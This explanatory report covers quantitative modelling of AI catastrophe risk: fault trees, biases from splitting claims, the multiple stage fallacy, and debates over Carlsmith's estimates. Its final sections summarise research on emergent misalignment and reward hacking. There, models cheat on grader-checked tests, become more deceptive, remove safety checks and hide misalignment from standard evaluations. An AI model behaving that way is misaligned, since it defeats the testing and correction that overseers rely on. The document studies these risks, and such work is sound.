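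Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, turn this into a procedure. (This is Steve Barrett, not the Anthony Barrett of the 2017 fault tree.) They divide an attack into steps because an expert can judge a narrow question more easily than a broad one, and because a narrow step can be matched with a particular test of AI ability. The steps also show where a defence would do most good. In a small check of the method, they gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities and the reasons for them. They had falsified three of the probabilities, and the expert objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the check involved only one expert, in a field with many real attacks to compare against.

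Their models also include the number of attempts, which cut-set order leaves out. An attack with six steps, each with a 50% chance of success, succeeds only 1.6% of the time. But a hundred independent attempts give a 79% chance of at least one success, so a high-order cut set can still be likely to occur when attackers can keep trying.

Murray and colleagues describe several drawbacks of splitting an attack into more steps. An expert asked whether a state's hackers would get into a network can draw on a general sense of how often they do, but if the modeller lists particular ways in, the list will miss some. Experts may also imagine different mechanisms for different steps, so that the combined estimate doesn't describe a coherent attack. A single model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. The team therefore stops splitting when an expert can estimate each step, and avoids steps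 that help the attacker but aren't necessary, or that repeat an earlier failure.

The preprint's path for deceptive alignment may break the rule against repetition, because corrigibility training is arguably one of the alignment techniques. If it is, the model includes one safeguard twice, and removing the duplicate raises the path's probability from 0.027 to 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.045.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) is more doubtful about detail. It reports scepticism among the 22 experts at a workshop about whether the available data justify complex models. Where evidence is sparse, fine detail may give "a false sense of accuracy", and coarser models may be more stable. Part of the problem is that the number of possible correlations grows faster than the number of parameters. Five parameters have 10 pairs that might be correlated, and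 ten have 45. By the same formula, the preprint's 6 threats and 17 barrier entries have 253 pairs, and its model sets all of these correlations to zero.

Murray and Papadatos also helped write the workshop report, so the two sides overlap. Both accept that harm results from a sequence of steps, and they disagree mainly about how many of those steps anyone can estimate. The SaferAI approach is more convincing for cyberattacks, where there are past incidents to learn from. For loss of control, where there are no relevant incidents, the workshop report's caution seems better founded. However, a coarse model can hide a shared cause just as easily as a detailed one can miss it by multiplying probabilities as if the steps were independent.

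Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different structures and comparing them. Similar results should raise confidence, and differences show the modellers which assumptions matter. Weather forecasters do something similar, but they can give more weight to models that have predicted well, which nobody can do for models of AI catastrophe. The models also need separate evidence, because a result that matches Carlsmith's adds very little if it was calculated from Carlsmith's numbers.

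Jackson and colleagues add that models with different totals may still agree about which safety measure would help most. But the ranking can also depend on what the modeller merges. In the preprint's sensitivity analysis, alignment techniques are the most influential group of barriers, moving the total by about 10.5% in either direction. They are grouped because they appear under three threats. Computing limits also appear under three threats, but the analysis omits them. Varying them over their published range in the same way would move the total by about 11.5%, which would rank them first.

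Agreed lists of basic events would make such comparisons easier. Modellers of cyberattacks can use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, so two teams can at least count the same steps. According to Jackson and colleagues, there is no equivalent catalogue for loss of control.

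## How splitting a claim changes the probability people give it

A correct split leaves the probability of the top event unchanged only if the probabilities of the parts are consistent with that of the whole. In models of AI catastrophe, most of these probabilities are human judgements, which depend partly on how an event is described. Listing more alternatives, any of which is enough (an OR split), tends to raise the total probability people give. Listing more steps that must all occur (an AND split) may lower it, but the evidence is less direct.

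### Fault trees with missing branches

The best-known experiment on the first effect used a fault tree for a car that won't start. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave the full tree six named branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine, and mischief. Each listed specific causes, such as corroded terminals or lights left on. A seventh branch was labelled "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures would fall under each branch, after the researchers warned them in the instructions that the named branches probably did not cover everything.

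Some students saw the full tree, and others saw a tree with three branches missing. Cars still break down for the reasons on the missing branches, so the second group should have added those branches' share to "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the students' results, along with those of professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

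| Group | Branches missing | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | none | 7.8% | – |
| 29 students | starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | none | 6.0% | – |
| 16 mechanics | starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The last column is the sum of what the full-tree group gave to the missing branches and to "all other problems". Most of the missing share went to the branches still on the page. Students who saw the full tree blamed the battery for 26% of failures, compared with 43% among those who saw the first shortened tree. A second study repeated the finding, and people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures of all kinds to be less likely.

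Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. This seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", compared with 16% for the students who saw the same tree, though the groups of mechanics were very small. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly reports that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still did not adjust fully.

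Fischhoff and colleagues also varied the amount of detail without leaving anything out. Adding more causes under the existing branches made little difference, but when they split one branch into two, people gave the two a larger combined share than they had given the one. The number of items people have to estimate apparently matters more than the amount of detail under each.

It is less clear why people neglect the missing branches. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. The first is availability, meaning that causes nobody mentions are harder to bring to mind. The second is ambiguity. One person might count a corroded cable as a battery problem and another as an ignition problem, so people may assign some of the missing causes to the remaining branches. The third is credibility, since people may assume that whoever drew the tree included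 the important causes. That assumption has some basis, because a published tree usually contains what its maker thought most important, but its accuracy depends on the maker's knowledge. It is probably quite accurate for a car, but nobody can yet draw a tree for AI catastrophe from a record of past cases.

### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) offers a general account of such results. In this theory people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description A has some degree of support, s(A), which stands for the strength of the evidence that comes to mind. The judged probability of A rather than its alternative B is

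s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The important assumption is about what happens when someone "unpacks" a description into separate possibilities. If A₁ and A₂ are two exclusive ways in which A could happen, and together cover all of A, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Suppose that "AI causes a catastrophe" has a support of 1 for some reader and "AI does not cause a catastrophe" has a support of 4. The reader's probability of catastrophe is 1/5, or 20%. If a writer replaces the first description with three specific routes to catastrophe that have a combined support of 1.5, the probability rises to 1.5/5.5, or 27%. If the writer instead splits the second description into several ways of avoiding catastrophe with a combined support of 6, the probability falls to 1/7, or 14%. In either case, the reader has learned nothing about AI, except perhaps that certain possibilities exist.

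When people compare only two descriptions, the two judged probabilities should add up to 100% under the theory, and Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirm this. A reader who checks each of the three answers this way will therefore find nothing wrong, and will see the inconsistency only by comparing the answers with each other.

Physicians make the same error. In one test, a group of physicians judged the probability of a patient's possible illnesses from a short list: gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy, and "none of the above". A second group's list also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. The first group gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50%, while the second gave the same possibilities, including the three now named, a total of 69%.

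Tversky and Koehler found that the effect of splitting is stronger when people judge the probability of a single case than when they judge frequencies. In the car experiment, people judged frequencies ("for every 100 times"). AI catastrophe is a single case, so if the result carries over, the effect may be larger for AI risk than it was in the car experiment.

### The pull towards equal shares

Unpacking can remind people of possibilities they had forgotten, but the number of categories can affect an estimate even without such reminders. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* gives an example from experiments published in 2003. One question asks for the probability that Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week, and another asks for the probability that the hottest day of the week will be Sunday. These are the same event, but the first wording suggests two possibilities,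 that Sunday is hotter or that it isn't, and the second suggests seven. People's answers leaned towards 1/2 with the first wording and towards 1/7 with the second.

Fox and Clemen found the same bias in the kind of interview that risk analysts use to collect probabilities from experts. Their *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) suggests that people typically start by giving every listed category an equal share of the probability, then adjust too little for what they know. The analyst usually chooses the categories. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, which explores ways to reduce the bias, models a judgement as a weighted mixture of the person's evidence and the equal shares.

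With made-up weights, the mixture shows what an OR split can do. Say that a person's evidence supports a 10% probability for "alignment fails", and that the person gives it three quarters of the weight and gives equal shares the remaining quarter. With the two categories "fails" and "does not fail", the estimate is

0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.2

If the analyst splits "fails" into three kinds of failure, there are four categories, and equal shares would put 75% on failure. The total probability of failure rises to 0.26. Splitting "does not fail" into three kinds of success instead lowers it to 0.14. An analyst can therefore raise or lower the number, deliberately or not, by choosing which side to list in detail.

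### Several steps that must all occur

The experiments on AND are mostly about something slightly different, which is how people judge several required events when they give one answer for all of them. They tend to go too high. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1974), describe a study in which people chose between bets on drawing coloured marbles from a bag, putting each marble back before the next draw:

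- Drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red, which has a probability of 48%.
- Drawing one red marble from a bag that is half red, which has a probability of 50%.
- Drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red, which has a probability of 52%.

Most people preferred the first bet to the second and the second to the third, although the first was the least likely to win and the third the most likely. Tversky and Kahneman explain that people start from the probability of a single draw (90% or 10%) and do not move far enough from it. For the same reason, they expect people to overestimate the chance that a plan with many necessary steps will succeed, and to underestimate the chance that a system with many essential parts will fail.

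Adding a requirement can even make an event look *more* likely. In a 1983 experiment that *Conjunction Fallacy* describes, 125 students could win $25 by betting on a sequence of colours in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the front. Any rolls that contain the longer sequence also contain the shorter one, so the shorter one is the better bet. Yet 65% of the students chose the longer one, presumably because its extra green makes it look more typical of a mostly green die. In research from the same year, professional forecasters made a similar mistake. One group gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in US-Soviet diplomatic relations than another group gave to a break in relations for any reason. The invasion gave the first group a plausible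 cause for the break.

So a vivid story with six steps may strike a reader as more likely than it should. But someone who writes a premise chain estimates each step separately and then multiplies. Here the pull towards equal shares works in the opposite direction, because each premise is a question with two answers and a person who starts from equal shares starts from 50%. Judging each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones hold does not obviously remove the pull, since Fox found in *Partition-Edit-Count* that small changes in the wording and grouping of events also shift people's answers to questions about conditional probability.

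The next table shows what happens when a person answers every yes-or-no question with a weighted average of 50% (one quarter of the weight) and the correct probability (three quarters). Within each row, every step has the same correct probability, given the earlier steps, and these probabilities multiply to the correct total.

| Correct probability of the whole claim | Estimate of the whole claim | Product of estimates for two steps | Product of estimates for six steps |
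|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Splitting a claim lowers the estimate in every row, but sometimes this makes the estimate more accurate. When the claim is 90% likely, splitting it into six steps gives an estimate less than half the true probability. When the claim is 1% likely, the six-step estimate is almost exactly right, while the direct estimate is 13 times too high. Whether a long chain of premises improves an estimate therefore depends on the true probability of the conclusion, which is itself in dispute.

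The weights in this example are invented, and real people may behave differently. A direct test would have the same people estimate an uncertain future event both as a whole and as a chain of conditional steps. None of the experiments above did this, so the AND effect in risk models is a plausible inference from related findings.

### The multiple stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gave the name "multiple stage fallacy" to the suspected error of listing many stages that an outcome supposedly has to pass through, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying them to reach a very low total. His standard example is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, in which Donald Trump had to survive six stages to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump about a 50% chance at each stage, for a total of about 2%, but Trump won.

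The arithmetic can mislead even when every number looks generous. Suppose that the correct probability of some claim is 0.9, and that someone presents it as 24 statements which must all be true. A listener who gives each statement 0.95 will arrive at

0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.29

The listener would have to give each of the two dozen statements a probability of about 0.996, on average, for their product to reach 0.9. Few people are comfortable giving even one uncertain statement a probability that high.

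The product of the probabilities is exact when each one is conditional on the earlier events, so multiplying them is not in itself a fallacy. If the product is wrong, at least one of the probabilities must be wrong or the events are not all necessary. Defenders of the concept of the fallacy mostly accept this, but they object to how people choose the numbers and the stages.

The most common mistake is failing to condition properly on the earlier premises. Suppose the sweets in a jar are all red, all green or all blue, each with probability 1/3. Someone who calculates the probability of drawing 100 blue sweets in a row by multiplying 1/3 by itself 100 times gets about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸. But after the first blue sweet, the rest are certain to be blue, so the answer is 1/3. In AI risk the dependence is looser but works the same way. If a company has failed to prevent three problems with its systems,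 this is evidence that it will fail to prevent the fourth. Anyone estimating the probability of a late premise has to imagine a world in which all the earlier ones have come true, and ask what else would probably be true there.

People also treat optional stages as required. This is a mistake in the tree, and careful conditioning can't fix it because the product of the stage probabilities leaves out every route that skips the optional stage. Carlsmith's premise about strong incentives may be an example.

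The remaining problem is people's reluctance to use extreme probabilities. The proposed cure is to tell them to be bolder about every step, but this is not safe advice in general. A probability of 0.996 means odds of more than 200 to 1, and people who give such odds are often wrong. Slovic and colleagues report an experiment in which 66 people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. They were right 73% of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1, and 81% of the time at 1,000 to 1. A second group, which first heard a 20-minute lecture on probability and odds, did somewhat better, but its answers at 50 to 1 or above were still right only 83% of the time. Pairs of causes of death may be harder to judge than the steps of a well-made argument.

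### The same error on the side of safety

The same arithmetic can make *survival* look unlikely, as it can with Soares's 16 requirements. Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* gives a short example in which humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers work on alignment seriously and competently. Someone trying to be modest might give these conditions 50%, 75% and 60%, and conclude that survival has a 22.5% chance. Soares doesn't endorse the numbers, but uses them to show what a conjunctive case for doom feels like from the inside.

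In a reply printed alongside, Carlsmith says nobody should be certain that all three are necessary. For instance, a research community that isn't very competent might still solve an easy version of the problem, and humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare. This is the same objection about treating optional steps as required, here made against a pessimist's argument.

The 24-step example also works in this direction. Suppose a pessimist says that two dozen things will change once AI systems become too powerful for people to correct, and that the systems must cope safely with all of them. If the chance of coping with each is 0.95, multiplying the chances gives a 71% risk of disaster. But if all 24 depend largely on one fact, such as how well good behaviour in training carries over to new situations, the correct risk could be 10%. An optimist might point to image generators,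 which have to draw hands, birds and pleasing combinations of colour. A sceptic could once have multiplied the chances of success at each task to argue that such programs were hopeless. The programs exist because a single ability to generalise covers most of the list. The pessimist can reasonably reply that developers improved image generators over many attempts, and that the failed attempts killed no one.

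Soares advises writing both a conjunctive account of catastrophe and a conjunctive account of survival, and working to reconcile them. On this view, shortening the chain of premises for catastrophe or restating it as a list of ways to survive isn't enough. If people lean towards 50% on each premise, six premises will put the probability of survival near 63/64 and three will put it near 7/8, whether the writer phrases them as steps to catastrophe or as ways to survive.

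Eli Lifland, who also reviewed the report, thinks a chain of premises ending in catastrophe hides the number of actors. Readers picture one AI system, or one group of them, and ask whether it would take over. Safety requires that nobody release such a system. If ten developers each had an independent 10% chance of releasing one, the chance that at least one would is about 65%. A high probability for the premise that someone does so might then be correct even if it feels overconfident. Carlsmith agreed this point matters, but thought a full analysis of what a good outcome requires would bring in too many other questions, such as how people might misuse AI systems that work as intended.

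### Whether Carlsmith's estimate commits the fallacy

Soares suspects that splitting a claim into stages lowers the probability people give it. For Carlsmith's shorter, three-premise version, Soares gives 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, and adds that even these may be too low because of the multiple stage fallacy. Rob Bensinger, commenting on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, objected that an estimate of 5% amounts to 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed to Bensinger like a lot.

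Carlsmith replies, in the discussion of the draft, that refusing to divide a claim can hide how many things it requires. In the exchange with Soares, Carlsmith also says that an argument has a true degree of "conjunctiveness", which a good formulation should bring out. For example, the prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them really has several parts, so a forecaster should multiply the probabilities of those parts. Where one factor drives several premises, Carlsmith recommends making that factor a premise itself. In Trump's case, that premise might have been "Trump is an unusually effective campaigner", with some allowance for the chance that he could win without being one.

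This is good advice, but it's harder to follow for AI. Carlsmith's candidates for such a factor include very rapid growth in AI abilities, general incompetence in how society responds, and the possibility that "Eliezer is right about stuff". The last, which refers to Eliezer Yudkowsky, can correlate a person's beliefs about things that are unrelated in the world. For example, how hard alignment is may have nothing to do with how soon powerful AI arrives, but learning that Yudkowsky was right about one would be a reason to trust him about the other. Anyone who multiplies personal probabilities has to allow for correlations both in the world and in their own beliefs.

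The argument resumed on LessWrong, an online forum, in 2025. A critic cited Carlsmith's 5% as an example of the fallacy and said that the report gave only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI. Another participant pointed out that the 80% was for *strong incentives* to build APS systems, a much narrower category, assuming that building them is feasible. The critic accepted the correction. But the participant who made it also thought that the report commits the fallacy, since an AI takeover could happen without strong incentives, and put the premise itself at around 90%.

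A third participant thought even 90% was far too low and offered a bet, with spending of a billion dollars a year as the test. The two had different events in mind, and each could have been right about their own version of the premise. The defender of 90% agreed that people would already pay more than $50 billion for a strong APS system, but left the other 10% for the possibility that some other kind of AI would be more competitive by the time anyone could build such a system.

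Although this premise is hotly debated, it has little effect on Carlsmith's total. Raising it from 80% to 100% and leaving the others alone increases the product from 5.1% to 6.4%. A critic has to change the estimates for alignment and for what happens after deployment to get near Soares's 77%, and that requires arguments about AI as well as arithmetic.

### What reviewers and forecasters said

Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, asked a dozen people to review the report and give their own probabilities for its claims. It asked only for rough probabilities in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, to get a "loose sense" of how each reviewer regarded the claims. Nine reviewers gave figures for all six premises and an overall probability. In the next table, all figures are percentages, and the product column shows each reviewer's six premise figures multiplied together.

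| Reviewer | Possibility | Incentives | Alignment Difficulty | Power-Seeking | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 43.5 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30.0 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 11.4 | 12 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9.0 | 9 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
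| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2.3 | 2 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |

For eight of the nine reviewers, the overall figure is within a percentage point of the product of the probabilities they gave the premises. Most of them probably got the overall figure by multiplying, so these figures can't show whether the premises distorted their judgement.

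Daniel Kokotajlo is the exception, with an overall estimate of 65%, about 1.5 times the 43.5% that the premises give. Kokotajlo's review raises the multiple stage fallacy as a concern, and the fallacy would produce this kind of gap. But the gap would also appear if Kokotajlo saw a substantial risk from routes that the six premises leave out, so the case isn't clear evidence of biased judgement.

The table also shows that people can reach very different products without disagreeing violently about any single premise. Kokotajlo's product is more than 100 times Ben Garfinkel's, yet their largest disagreement about one premise, Alignment Difficulty, is a factor of five, and they almost agree on Incentives. A slight lean towards pessimism or optimism on every premise compounds across all six. If that lean comes from a single underlying view, such as a general trust or distrust of how institutions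 behave under pressure, multiplying the premises counts the same disagreement repeatedly.

Open Philanthropy also paid for a larger exercise with superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023) reports the results. The forecasters worked alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform, and updated their answers in May 2023. Their median estimates for the six premises were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%.

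The forecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, with probabilities that multiply to 42%, compared with his 21%. They were far more optimistic about the rest. Given the first three premises, the chance of a catastrophe is about 25% by Carlsmith's estimates and 0.5% by the forecasters' medians. Part of the gap comes from the final premise, on whether the loss of all human control would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith regards this as substantially a question of ethics, so he is less inclined to defer to forecasters about it.

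The superforecasters also directly estimated the probability that all six premises are true. Their median estimate was 1%, about five times the 0.2% obtained by multiplying the medians for the six premises, as one would expect from the multiple stage fallacy.

However, the product of the median estimates for each premise can differ from the median overall estimate, even when every forecaster is consistent. Suppose three forecasters estimate two premises. The first gives them 90% and 10%, the second gives them 10% and 90%, and the third gives both 10%. If each multiplies correctly, their overall estimates are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%. But the median for each premise is 10%, and the product of those medians is 1%. Testing whether the superforecasters committed the fallacy therefore requires comparing each person's product with the same person's direct estimate. The survey included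 a question about whether the two differed significantly, and in which direction, but the question named the fallacy. An answer given after such a prompt, by someone who has just worked through six premises, is weaker evidence than an estimate made before seeing them.

A second set of questions described the danger differently. The superforecasters gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070, half the chance they gave for APS systems by the same date. The two terms have different definitions, so the answers do not contradict each other, but Carlsmith doubts that the definitions justify so large a gap. Assuming general intelligence does arrive by 2070, the superforecasters put the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control systems by 2200 at 6%. Multiplying by 40% gives 2.4%, more than twice their 1% for the six premises. Some of that difference must come from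 the extra 130 years and from routes to catastrophe outside the premises, and it is impossible to tell from the survey how much, if any, comes from asking the question in fewer steps.

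## What AI experiments and incidents show about the event "alignment fails"

Most of the models described so far give "alignment fails" a single probability, although it covers several failures that can happen at different times. Experiments on current AI systems can show whether these failures tend to occur together, which a modeller needs to know before counting them as separate events. The experiments cannot supply the probability that alignment fails.

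### Four parts of one event

Suppose that a developer trains an AI system, tests it, releases it, and corrects any faults that appear later. "Alignment fails" may then contain four events:

- The training objective is wrong (w). For example, the program that grades a model's coding exercises gives full marks when the model has altered the tests.
- The model learns a different goal from the one its developers trained (l). For example, training rewards honest advice, but the model learns to give advice that pleases people, because the two coincided in training.
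- Testing misses the problem (t).
- Correction after deployment fails (d).

Either w or l is enough to give the system an unintended goal, so an OR gate joins them. Testing and correction must both fail as well, assuming that the developer would not release a system that had failed its tests. This gives

A = (w + l)·t·d = w·t·d + l·t·d

which has two minimal cut sets of order 3. The minimal path sets are {w, l}, {t} and {d}.

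In the small tree T = M + A·O, A meant only that the system had an unintended goal. A modeller who moves testing and correction into A has to take them out of O, or the tree will count the same safeguards twice. If oversight fails exactly when t and d both occur, these three trees describe the same danger:

| What "alignment fails" includes | Tree | Orders |
|---|---|---|
| Only the unintended goal | M + (w + l)·O | 1, 2, 2 |
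| All four parts | M + (w + l)·t·d | 1, 3, 3 |
| All four parts, with d split into "retraining fails" and "shutdown fails" | M + (w + l)·t·d₁·d₂ | 1, 4, 4 |

It is often hard to tell w from l. A model that cheats may have learned exactly what a careless grader rewarded, or a broader willingness to cheat. This uncertainty doesn't affect the cut-set order, because the two are alternatives. Dependence between the unintended goal, testing and correction matters much more.

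Suppose an unintended goal has probability 0.2, and testing and correction each fail with probability 0.1. If all three events are independent, A has probability 0.002. But a system with an unintended goal may be harder to test and correct. If testing fails half the time when there is such a goal, and correction fails half the time when there is such a goal and testing has failed, the probability of A is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. This is 25 times as high, but the order is still 3. The order falls only if some event is enough by itself to cause several of the parts, as when the engine that drives both fire pumps fails.

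### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

The best-known evidence for a common cause comes from experiments on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave in unrelated ways. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The examples were answers to 6,000 programming requests, and they contained insecure code that the users had not asked for and were not warned about.

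Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that the model trained on insecure code praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the questions' wording evoked programming. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned. Neither did models trained on the same insecure answers when users had asked for them for teaching purposes, which suggests that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect varied between models from the start and was strongest in GPT-4o and one open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

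In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI then trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Wrong advice on any of them made the model broadly misaligned, while correct advice did not. After training on bad car maintenance advice, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

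Wang and colleagues also found a pattern of activity inside the model that grew stronger after the bad training and that also appears when the model processes the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four open models, where strengthening a single pattern produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. These interventions are better evidence of a common cause than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed one pattern and several behaviours changed with it.

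A modeller should therefore not multiply the probabilities of several kinds of misbehaviour as if they were independent. Most of these behaviours result from the same part of the tree, the unintended goal. Praise for Nazis and bad medical advice can both follow from l without any failure of testing, and in these experiments a few dozen questions were enough to expose the problem. Only a cause that also defeats testing or correction would lower the order of A.

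### When the objective is wrong

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the developers measure success, so it starts with a wrong objective. Wang and colleagues trained two copies of a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family on the same kind of programming tasks. The copy whose grader did not notice altered tests cheated about 80% of the time by the end of training, while the copy with a stricter grader almost never cheated.

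Both copies scored 0% on the main misalignment test, which had 44 questions. In more specific tests, the cheating copy more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it did not have, and more often removed safety checks that conflicted with its task. The wrong objective had made the model more deceptive, which could make testing harder, and more inclined to remove oversight, which could make correction harder. It did not make either failure certain, since the researchers found both changes once they looked for them. The result supports a higher probability for w·t·d than multiplying the three separate probabilities would give, but not a lower order.

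In November 2025, Anthropic reported broader effects in models that had learned to reward hack during a realistic version of its own training. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic then gave the models ordinary safety training on chat conversations. Misalignment fell to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the models carried out tasks as agents. The chat tests therefore missed the misalignment that the safety training had failed to remove. A developer who relied on both would have had less protection than a tree that treats them as separate safeguards implies.

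Anthropic also weakened the link between cheating and other misbehaviour by telling models during training that cheating was allowed, which reduced the wider misalignment by 75 to 90%. Anthropic suggests that models learn from their earliest training text to associate cheating with other bad conduct, and that the permission interrupts this association. If so, developers partly control how strongly the parts of "alignment fails" depend on one another, so a modeller cannot apply an estimate of that dependence from one company's models to another's.

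### Fixes that hide a problem from the tests

Dubiński and colleagues looked for blind spots of this kind. In one experiment they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions. But when a question mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

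They also mixed the insecure code with harmless chat data, a proposed remedy for emergent misalignment. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. Asking for the answers in a programming format raised the share to 25%. The teaching-purposes control also produced more misalignment than it had first appeared to. A newer model, GPT-4.1, trained on that data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions resembled the teaching requests, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero.

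In these experiments, a single cause comes close to producing two parts of the tree. Training on such a mixture both gives the model a bad tendency and confines that tendency to situations the standard tests do not cover. This training is therefore a shared event inside l and t, and together with a failure of correction it forms a cut set of order 2. This applies only to the standard tests. Testers who knew what was in the training data could add suitable questions, but Dubiński and colleagues think testers who didn't know would be unlikely to guess them.

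Further training worked better, but some misaligned answers remained. After training on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, a GPT-4o model previously trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions in the programming format, about ten times its rate on the standard questions. A rate that low matters mainly in heavily used systems, where a million such questions would produce about 4,100 misaligned answers.

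### Behaviours that come apart

Other results are evidence against a single cause for all the misbehaviour. When Wang and colleagues retrained a misaligned model on a small amount of correct health advice, misaligned answers fell to 0.5%. However, the model still wrote insecure code more often than one retrained on secure code. The retraining had removed most of the broad misbehaviour but apparently left some of the narrow fault that had started it. Strengthening the toxic persona led the model to recommend more illegal acts, but it made no more factual errors than before.

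The most systematic comparison is the benchmark *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on 13 sets of bad examples and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour on subjects outside the training data. For 12 of the sets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these controls showed almost no change. In the next table, 0 means a behaviour did not change and 1 means it became as common as possible. The average covers all eight behaviours.

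| Model | Average | Deception | Hallucination | Sycophancy | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.730 | 0.438 | 0.643 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.320 | 0.223 | 0.172 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.271 | 0.005 | 0.105 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B have similar averages, but only Qwen3-8B became noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. In Gemma-4-31B, deception rose but almost nothing else did. The deception scores need careful interpretation because the models already gave deceptive answers in 46 to 70% of cases before the bad training. From a starting rate of 60%, a score of 0.425 would mean a rise to 77%. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, possibly because the training method left much of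 its unusual architecture untouched.

Domingues and colleagues also asked all 104 fine-tuned models the eight standard questions from the original experiment. The share of misaligned answers explained about 60% of the variation in the models' detailed profiles, so the behaviours have a good deal in common. But it explained only 28% of the variation in deception, so a low score on these questions is poor evidence that a model isn't deceptive. This complicates estimating t, because deception is the behaviour most likely to defeat testing.

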